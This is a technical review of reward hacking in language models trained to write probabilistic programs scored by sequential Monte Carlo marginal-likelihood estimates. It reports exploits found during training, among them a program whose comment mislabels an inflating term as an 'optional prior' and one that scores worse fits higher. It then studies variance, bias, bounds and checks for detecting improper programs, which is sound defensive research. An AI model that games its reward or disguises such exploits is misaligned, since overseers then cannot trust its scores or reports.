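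Karwowski and colleagues write in their abstract that SafeStan suppresses likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. The test on M found no improper programs in 218 samples from runs with the SafeStan-style checker, or in 420 from runs with the judge. If improper programs were as common as in the unchecked runs (1.1%), a sample of 218 would contain none about 8% of the time, so the SafeStan result could be chance. For the judge's 420 samples, that probability is less than 1%.

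However, the judge penalised only three programs in 12 steps, which is probably too few to explain why almost every program was honest throughout. The runs may also have differed from the unchecked ones in other ways. Running the same prompts and seeds with the checker on and off would test whether the checker was responsible.

### Linear regression, with and without SMC

Karwowski and colleagues also report smaller experiments on regression. In one, Qwen3-4B wrote PyMC programs for a regression with three coefficients. At step 11 it produced a program that adds log σ − 1 to the score, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In a code comment, the model described this term as an optional prior that improves identifiability. The term multiplies each weight by σ/e. M is infinite because the program draws σ from a half-Cauchy distribution, which has an infinite mean.

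A second regression experiment did not use SMC at all. The policy was a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and wrote Stan programs with a single unknown, the slope β. With only one unknown, a grid of values for β can replace the sampler. The reward was the average over eight held-out points of

log Z(training data and new point) − log Z(training data)

The score is the log density that the fitted program assigns to a new point. The same program always gets the same score on the same data, so Monte Carlo noise did not contribute to the exploits that followed.

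The most successful exploit appeared at epoch 88 and received a reward of 1,841.57, when the average was −2.86. The program adds its squared prediction errors to the score, so a line that fits worse scores higher. The exact integral over β is infinite because the errors keep growing as the line gets steeper, and the computed score is finite only because the grid covers a limited range of β. Another program adds β times a log density, which turns a penalty for poor predictions into a bonus when β is negative.

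The policy repeatedly produced such programs but did not learn to write them consistently. Over 200 training steps, the estimated rate of likelihood hacking rose, but the 95% confidence interval for the slope included zero, as did the interval for the share of reward that came from hacking. Meanwhile, the proportion of unique programs fell to about 5%. When all programs in a group are identical and the score has no noise, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Karwowski and colleagues consider this loss of variety the main obstacle, though they caution that their observations do not establish the cause.

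Some of the regression prompts also suggested ways to exploit the reward. One system prompt recommended unnormalised log-density terms as a "compact high-score pattern" and gave an example that scores every response twice. For a new response, the example has a total mass of about 0.36 instead of 1, so copying it would usually lower the score. This fits the experimenters' statement that their examples contained no high-scoring exploits. But the policy did not have to discover unnormalised terms by itself, because the prompt recommended them.

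### Systems that use model scores without training on them

Other recent systems have language models write probabilistic programs but leave the language model unchanged. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) constrains a small language model's output so that its programs contain valid distributions and parameters. If a program then fails reliability checks, the system regenerates its prior or likelihood. This search selects programs using diagnostics of the fit rather than the marginal likelihood, so a program might still pass because it is easy to fit.

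*Sequential Monte Carlo Program Synthesis with Refinement Proposals* (2026), a workshop talk, uses the marginal likelihood more directly, to guide a search for a deterministic program that reproduces given inputs and outputs. The search goes through probabilistic programs and uses the marginal likelihood of the examples to measure how close each program is to a solution. Unlike ordinary policy gradient training, such a search can favour programs that scored high by chance if it keeps the highest of many noisy estimates. But an inflated score is easy to detect at the end by checking whether the finished deterministic program reproduces the examples.

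*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) starts from a plain-language description of a problem. A language model writes many candidate models, an inference algorithm fits each one, and the final answer is a weighted average of their results. The weights are in principle proportional to each model's marginal likelihood Z, but according to *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026), the implementation uses exp(L), where L is a bound on log Z.

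Since the language model never receives the weights as a reward, it has no incentive to write improper programs. But if one program still adds 9.21 nats to its score, its weight becomes 10,000 times as large and it will probably dominate the average. At the 0.79% exploit rate of the untrained models in the coin experiment, a set of 200 candidates would contain at least one exploit about 80% of the time, though not every exploit raises the score.

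The bound causes a milder version of the problem that SMC creates for a policy. If L is further below log Z for some models than for others, the average gives too little weight to the models with the larger gap. An unbiased SMC estimate of Z could avoid part of this problem, because the weights depend on Z rather than log Z.

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) raises a different objection to weighting by marginal likelihood, which is that it assumes one of the candidates describes the data adequately. A language model may not have written such a candidate. The paper proposes stacking, which chooses the weights so that the combined model predicts well.

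## Evidence on ways to make the reward more reliable

Using more particles is the most direct way to improve the log estimate, but the estimate's standard deviation falls only as 1/√N, where N is the number of particles, so halving it takes four times as many. A trainer with a fixed budget can instead change how the particles are used, correct the estimate afterwards, improve the sampler, or check the programs that matter most.

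### One large run or several small ones

Suppose the budget is N particles and one run with all of them gives Z-hat a relative variance of v/N. Splitting the budget into R runs of N/R particles raises each run's relative variance to Rv/N. There are two ways to combine the runs:

- Averaging the R log estimates brings the variance back to about v/N. The bias stays at −Rv/(2N), which is R times the bias of the single large run.
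- Averaging the R values of Z-hat and then taking the logarithm gives about the same variance and a bias of only −v/(2N), the same as for the large run.

In Kitagawa's January measurements at a drift variance of 0.010, the log estimate was on average 0.91 nats too low with 1,000 particles and 0.20 nats too low with 10,000. Averaging the logs of ten 1,000-particle runs would leave the bias at −0.91. The standard deviation would be about 0.38 nats, lower than the 0.57 he measured for single runs of 10,000, but a policy trained on the estimate responds to the bias even when the noise is small.

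Averaging estimates of Z from several small runs works well only if each run is already fairly accurate. In the idealised formula for a long series, one run has a relative variance of exp(a) − 1, where a is vT/N, and the mean of four runs with a quarter of the particles each has a relative variance of [exp(4a) − 1]/4. Splitting therefore raises the variance only slightly when a = 0.1, from 0.105 to 0.123, but raises it from 1.7 to 13.4 when a = 1. The smaller runs can go on separate processors, and a large disagreement between them is a warning that the estimates are unreliable.

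### Estimating the noise from one run

Repeating a run many times to measure its noise takes a lot of computation. *Variance estimation in the particle filter* (Lee and Whiteley, 2016) showed how to estimate the variance from a single run by tracing the particles' ancestry. Each initial particle gets a number, and every copy inherits its parent's number. If most of the final particles descend from a few initial ones, the result depended heavily on a few random draws.

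Let fᵢ be the share of final particles that descend from initial particle i. For a sampler that resamples after each of T weightings, the estimated relative variance of Z-hat is

V = 1 − [N/(N − 1)]^(T+1) · (1 − Σᵢ fᵢ²)

The last factor is the chance that two randomly chosen final particles have different ancestors. Even with equal weights, random resampling makes some families larger than others, and the factor in square brackets offsets this on average. With 1,000 particles and ten steps, if family sizes have a variance of 25 around their mean of 1, V is 0.015, so the log estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.12 nats.

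Lee and Whiteley prove that Z-hat² times V is an unbiased estimate of the variance of Z-hat for any number of particles above one. They tested the method on a linear Gaussian model with 100 observations, a model of exchange-rate volatility and a tempered sampler with two separate modes. In all three tests, with 1,000 particles, averaging their estimate over several runs was more accurate than taking the sample variance of Z-hat from the same number of runs.

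The variance estimate V can also be used to choose the number of particles, N. Lee and Whiteley double N until V falls below a chosen threshold, then do a final run with that N and report only its result. A separate final run matters because the earlier runs helped decide when to stop. In 1,000 trials per threshold on the linear Gaussian model, the variance of the final estimates was close to the threshold.

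A related method estimates each step's contribution to the variance and gives more particles to the steps that contribute most. When one observation was an extreme outlier, reallocating the particles reduced the variance by a factor of about 40. On ordinary data from the same model, even the ideal allocation reduced it by less than a factor of two.

Tracing ancestry adds little computation, but it has three limits. V cannot exceed 1, so a single run cannot produce an estimate as large as 6.4, the relative variance that corresponds to a log variance of 2. The theory assumes independent draws in resampling, while PyMC resamples systematically and adapts its settings. If a run misses a mode, it has no particles there whose ancestry can be traced.

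Long series cause a further problem, because after enough resampling all the particles descend from one initial particle. V is then exactly 1, whatever the true variance. For averages over the particles, such as the mean hidden state, the corresponding variance estimate falls to zero. Olsson and Douc (2017), in *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters*, fix the problem for averages by tracing ancestry back only a set number of generations. Their estimate remains stable on long runs but has a bias, which shrinks geometrically as the number of generations grows.

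This fix does not carry over directly to Z-hat. Old sampling errors soon stop affecting an average over the current particles, but they all remain in Z-hat because it is a product over all steps. In Lee and Whiteley's linear Gaussian example, nearly all the variance of the estimated mean state came from the last few of 100 steps. Cutting off the ancestry at the same point when estimating the variance of Z-hat would leave out most of that variance.

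### Correcting the bias of the logarithm

The half-variance rule suggests adding V/2 to the log estimate, where V is an estimate of the relative variance. In the earlier example with two particles and weights of 0.9 or 0.1, the ordinary sample variance gives a correction of 0.32 nats when the weights differ and zero when they are equal. The average correction is 0.16 nats, which reduces the bias from −0.255 to −0.095 nats.

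The correction takes almost no extra computation once V is known. It does not reduce the noise, and it fails when the estimate of V is badly wrong. It also removes the guarantee that the average reward is at most log Z. A policy could then increase its reward by writing programs whose variance the method overestimates, although with the ancestry estimate this increase is at most half a nat.

Randomised truncation removes the bias completely, at least in theory. Let Dₖ be the logarithm of the mean of 2^k Z-hats, minus the average of the two logarithms computed from each half of them. The average of Dₖ is the amount of bias that the last doubling removed, so

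log Z = E[log Z-hat] + E[D₁] + E[D₂] + …

The method estimates the infinite sum by picking one term, D_K, at random with probability p_K and computing it from 2^K runs. It then returns the log estimate from one run plus D_K/p_K. Dividing by p_K compensates for the skipped terms, so the result averages to log Z, provided Z-hat is not too often close to zero.

The probabilities pₖ are difficult to choose. The expected number of runs is finite only if pₖ falls faster than 2^(−k), and the variance is finite only if pₖ falls more slowly than the average of Dₖ². For well-behaved estimates this average falls like 4^(−k), so probabilities proportional to 2^(−1.5k) satisfy both conditions, with an average of only 4.4 runs. If the average of Dₖ² falls as slowly as 2^(−k), no choice of pₖ makes both the expected number of runs and the variance finite.

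Randomised truncation can produce extreme rewards even when its variance is finite. Suppose 1% of runs find an important mode and return about 100 times Z, while the rest return a thousandth of Z. K is 5 in 1% of cases. If exactly one of the 32 runs then finds the mode, D₅ is 3.7, and dividing it by p₅ adds about 360 nats to the reward. The 20-nat cap that Karwowski and colleagues put on rewards would remove most of this increase and so bring back the downward bias. Randomised truncation can also push a proper coin program's reward above zero, so a positive reward would no longer be evidence of likelihood hacking.

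### Proposals and twist functions that look ahead

A better sampler reduces both the noise and the bias without more particles. Lee and Whiteley compared a bootstrap filter with a fully adapted filter on a linear Gaussian model. The adapted filter uses each observation when it proposes the state and resamples particles according to how well they predict the next observation. N times the relative variance of Z-hat was about 295 for the bootstrap filter and 41 for the adapted one. The adapted filter therefore needs about a seventh as many particles for the same relative variance, but it requires calculations that are possible only in some models.

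Looking more than one step ahead requires a function like the one that twisted variational SMC learns. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) learns such functions, called twists, for text. The particles are partly written texts, the prior is a fixed language model, and a score on the finished text replaces the likelihood. Z is the expected score of a text sampled from the model.

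The best twist for a partial text is the expected score of its completions. Computing it exactly requires summing over all possible completions, so Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it. Their contrastive method raises the twist's value for the beginnings of texts sampled from the target distribution and lowers it for beginnings that the current twist makes likely. The twist can guide resampling or directly change the probability of each next word. An inaccurate twist makes the weights more uneven but leaves Z-hat unbiased.

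One test used a small language model of children's stories and targeted ten-token continuations that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by ordinary sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling from the language model generally found none. Adding resampling with learned twists gave accurate estimates of log Z with enough particles. Using the twist to choose each token gave accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no further difference.

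Training each method took up to nine hours on one GPU, but usually less than four. This is reasonable for a model that somebody will use many times. But a policy that writes 800 new programs at every training step would need a twist that works for programs the twist was not trained on.

Later work mostly uses twists to steer what a model generates. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, both from 2025, build on the same learned twists. *Efficient Inference for Coupled Hidden Markov Models* (2025) is closer to statistical modelling, since it adapts the training objective to several hidden sequences that influence one another.

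A twist can be computed without training a network. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, estimate it by generating several continuations of a partial text and averaging their scores. To save computation, they do this only for low-scoring duplicates produced by resampling. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) finds that more samples make such an estimate more accurate but lengthen the run in proportion, so it trains a network instead. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that people can also design twists by hand, for example to reward a partial sentence that contains words typical of the desired construction.

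### Bounds on both sides of log Z

The average log estimate is a lower bound on log Z, but it doesn't show how far below log Z it is. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound by putting one exact posterior sample into the SMC run, making sure it survives every resampling step, and averaging the same log estimate over such runs.

This is the conditional SMC procedure from the second unbiasedness proof, where Z-hat = Z · f(u)/g(u). Ordinary runs have density g, and their average log estimate is log Z minus KL(g‖f). Runs with a retained posterior sample have density f, and their average log estimate is log Z plus KL(f‖g). Log Z therefore lies between the two averages.

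The upper bound requires an exact sample. If an approximate sample gives the runs some other density f′, their average is

log Z + KL(f′‖g) − KL(f′‖f)

which can be below log Z. In the earlier missed-mode example, log Z is −0.36 and the average log estimate with 500 prior draws is −1.06. With exact posterior samples, 71% of which fall in the small region, the upper bound is about 0.37. The gap of 1.4 nats shows that something is wrong. If the retained samples all came from the large region instead, the supposed upper bound would also be about −1.06, and the two numbers would agree on the wrong answer.

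Exact posterior samples are easy to get for simulated data. If an experimenter draws the unknowns from the prior and generates data from them, those unknowns are an exact posterior sample for that dataset. For real data, an experimenter can use rejection sampling, which means simulating repeatedly and keeping the unknowns only when the simulated data match the observations. This works if matches are common enough. When matches are too rare, there is usually no practical way to get the upper bound.

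Zhao and colleagues plot the gaps between their bounds and describe the bounds with 500 samples as generally tight. The table below gives the gap with a single sample, in nats, calculated from their tables. This gap is the sum of the two divergences between the proposal and the target. Distributional policy gradient trains the proposal to cover the whole target, whereas PPO tends to concentrate on part of it.

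| Task | Contrastive twists | Distributional policy gradient | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories, 20 tokens | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| One-star reviews, 10 tokens | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Filling in 15 missing tokens | 32.8 | 18.2 | 33.4 |

The gaps are small for the stories and reviews but very large for the missing text, where the sampler must connect a given opening to a given ending. Even there, 500 samples from the best proposal gave what Zhao and colleagues call relatively tight bounds. These results come from fixed language models with known scores, so they do not show how tight the bounds would be for programs that a policy writes.

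### Rescoring and cross-checking

Sharing random numbers between two programs helps only if their errors are strongly correlated. If each log estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.42. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce this to 0.13. A correlation that high is plausible only for programs with the same unknowns in the same order, and resampling weakens it, as Kitagawa's jagged curves showed. The trainer should also change the shared numbers at every step, or the policy can learn to exploit one lucky set.

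Unlike shared random numbers, rescoring the top candidates with fresh seeds removes the winner's curse from a search for the best program, provided that the old scores are not used in the result. In the earlier example with 160 candidates, a fresh run would cut the winner's apparent lead from 3.0 nats to 0.6 on average, apart from the log bias. If the experimenter then picks the best of several fresh scores, that score is also slightly inflated, so the reported score should come from one more run.

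Extra particles are most useful when two programs have similar marginal likelihoods. For the difference in log Z to be twice its standard error, the number of particles N must be about 4(v₁ + v₂)/δ², where v₁ and v₂ are the programs' relative variances per particle and δ is the true difference. With Lee and Whiteley's figures, separating two models that differ by 0.1 nats would take about 236,000 particles with the bootstrap filter and 33,000 with the adapted one. Treating such a small difference as a tie may be more sensible.

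Comparing SMC with a different inference method can reveal errors that all SMC runs share. For models with few unknowns, a grid is a good choice because it covers regions that random draws can miss. If the two estimates disagree, the comparison does not show which is wrong, and a 2.15-nat gap in Kitagawa's radar model remains unresolved for this reason. Agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are correct if both methods start from the same prior draws or make similar small moves.

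The table summarises which errors each check can detect.

| Check | Lucky score | Log bias | Mode that every run misses | Improper program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More particles | Yes | Yes | Only if a particle reaches it | No |
| Variance from ancestry | Shows the likely size | Shows the likely size | No | No |
| Fresh seed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bounds with exact posterior samples | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough samples | No |
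| Different inference method | Yes | Yes | If it explores differently | No |
| Total data mass M | No | No | Rarely | Yes |

Only the check on M detects an improper program, since the others test only whether the estimate is close to Z.

### An illustrative protocol for the coin task

The following protocol is an illustration, not a published procedure. It assumes that training, which used 500 particles per score, has finished and that the experimenter wants to find the best program.

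1. Shortlist the ten programs with the highest advantages. Raw rewards are not comparable across prompts, because the honest program scores −1.39 when the three flips match and −2.48 when they don't.
2. Apply a static check to the code, then run SMC with fresh seeds and 5,000 particles on each of the eight sequences. Reject a program if its log M is more than 0.05 from zero. For any proper program whose weights are at most 1, the standard deviation of the estimated M is at most about 0.013, so wrongful rejections should be rarer than one in 1,000.
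3. Average the eight log estimates, weighting each by the sequence's true probability of 1/4 or 1/12. For the honest program, this average has a standard deviation of about 0.006 nats.
4. If the leading programs are within two standard errors of each other, add particles. Resolving a difference of 0.01 nats takes about 14,000 particles per sequence for programs as noisy as the honest one. Treat smaller differences as ties.
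5. Compare the winner's eight values of Z with a grid calculation. Then get exact posterior samples by simulating flips from the program and keeping the unknowns that reproduce the observed sequence, and compute the upper bound. With 5,000 prior draws, the honest program's two bounds for three heads should be only about 0.0003 nats apart.
6. Run the winner once more with new seeds and report that score.

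Exact calculation gives the results that four of the earlier programs should get in steps 2 and 3:

| Program | M | Average log Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior on the bias | 1 | −1.94 | Best |
| Fair coin | 1 | −2.08 | 0.14 nats behind |
| Bias fixed at 0.9 | 1 | −3.61 | Far behind |
| Uniform prior plus log 10 | 10 | +0.37 | Rejected |

The program with a fixed bias could reach the shortlist because it scores −0.32 on a sequence of three heads. Scoring it on all eight possible sequences removes the effect of a lucky draw of data. Rerunning SMC on the same flips would not remove it.

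Steps 2 and 3 use 400,000 particles for ten programs, as many as Karwowski and colleagues would use to score 800 programs in one training step. As with the earlier check on M, the computation doubles with every extra flip.

The coin task is also too easy to test the protection against missed modes. Its likelihood cannot exceed 1, so a region that contributes 1/24 to Z must have a prior probability of at least 1/24. The chance that 500 prior draws all miss such a region is less than one in a billion. With 100 flips, Z would be much smaller and a region with very little prior probability could contain most of the posterior probability, so the comparisons in step 5 would matter much more.
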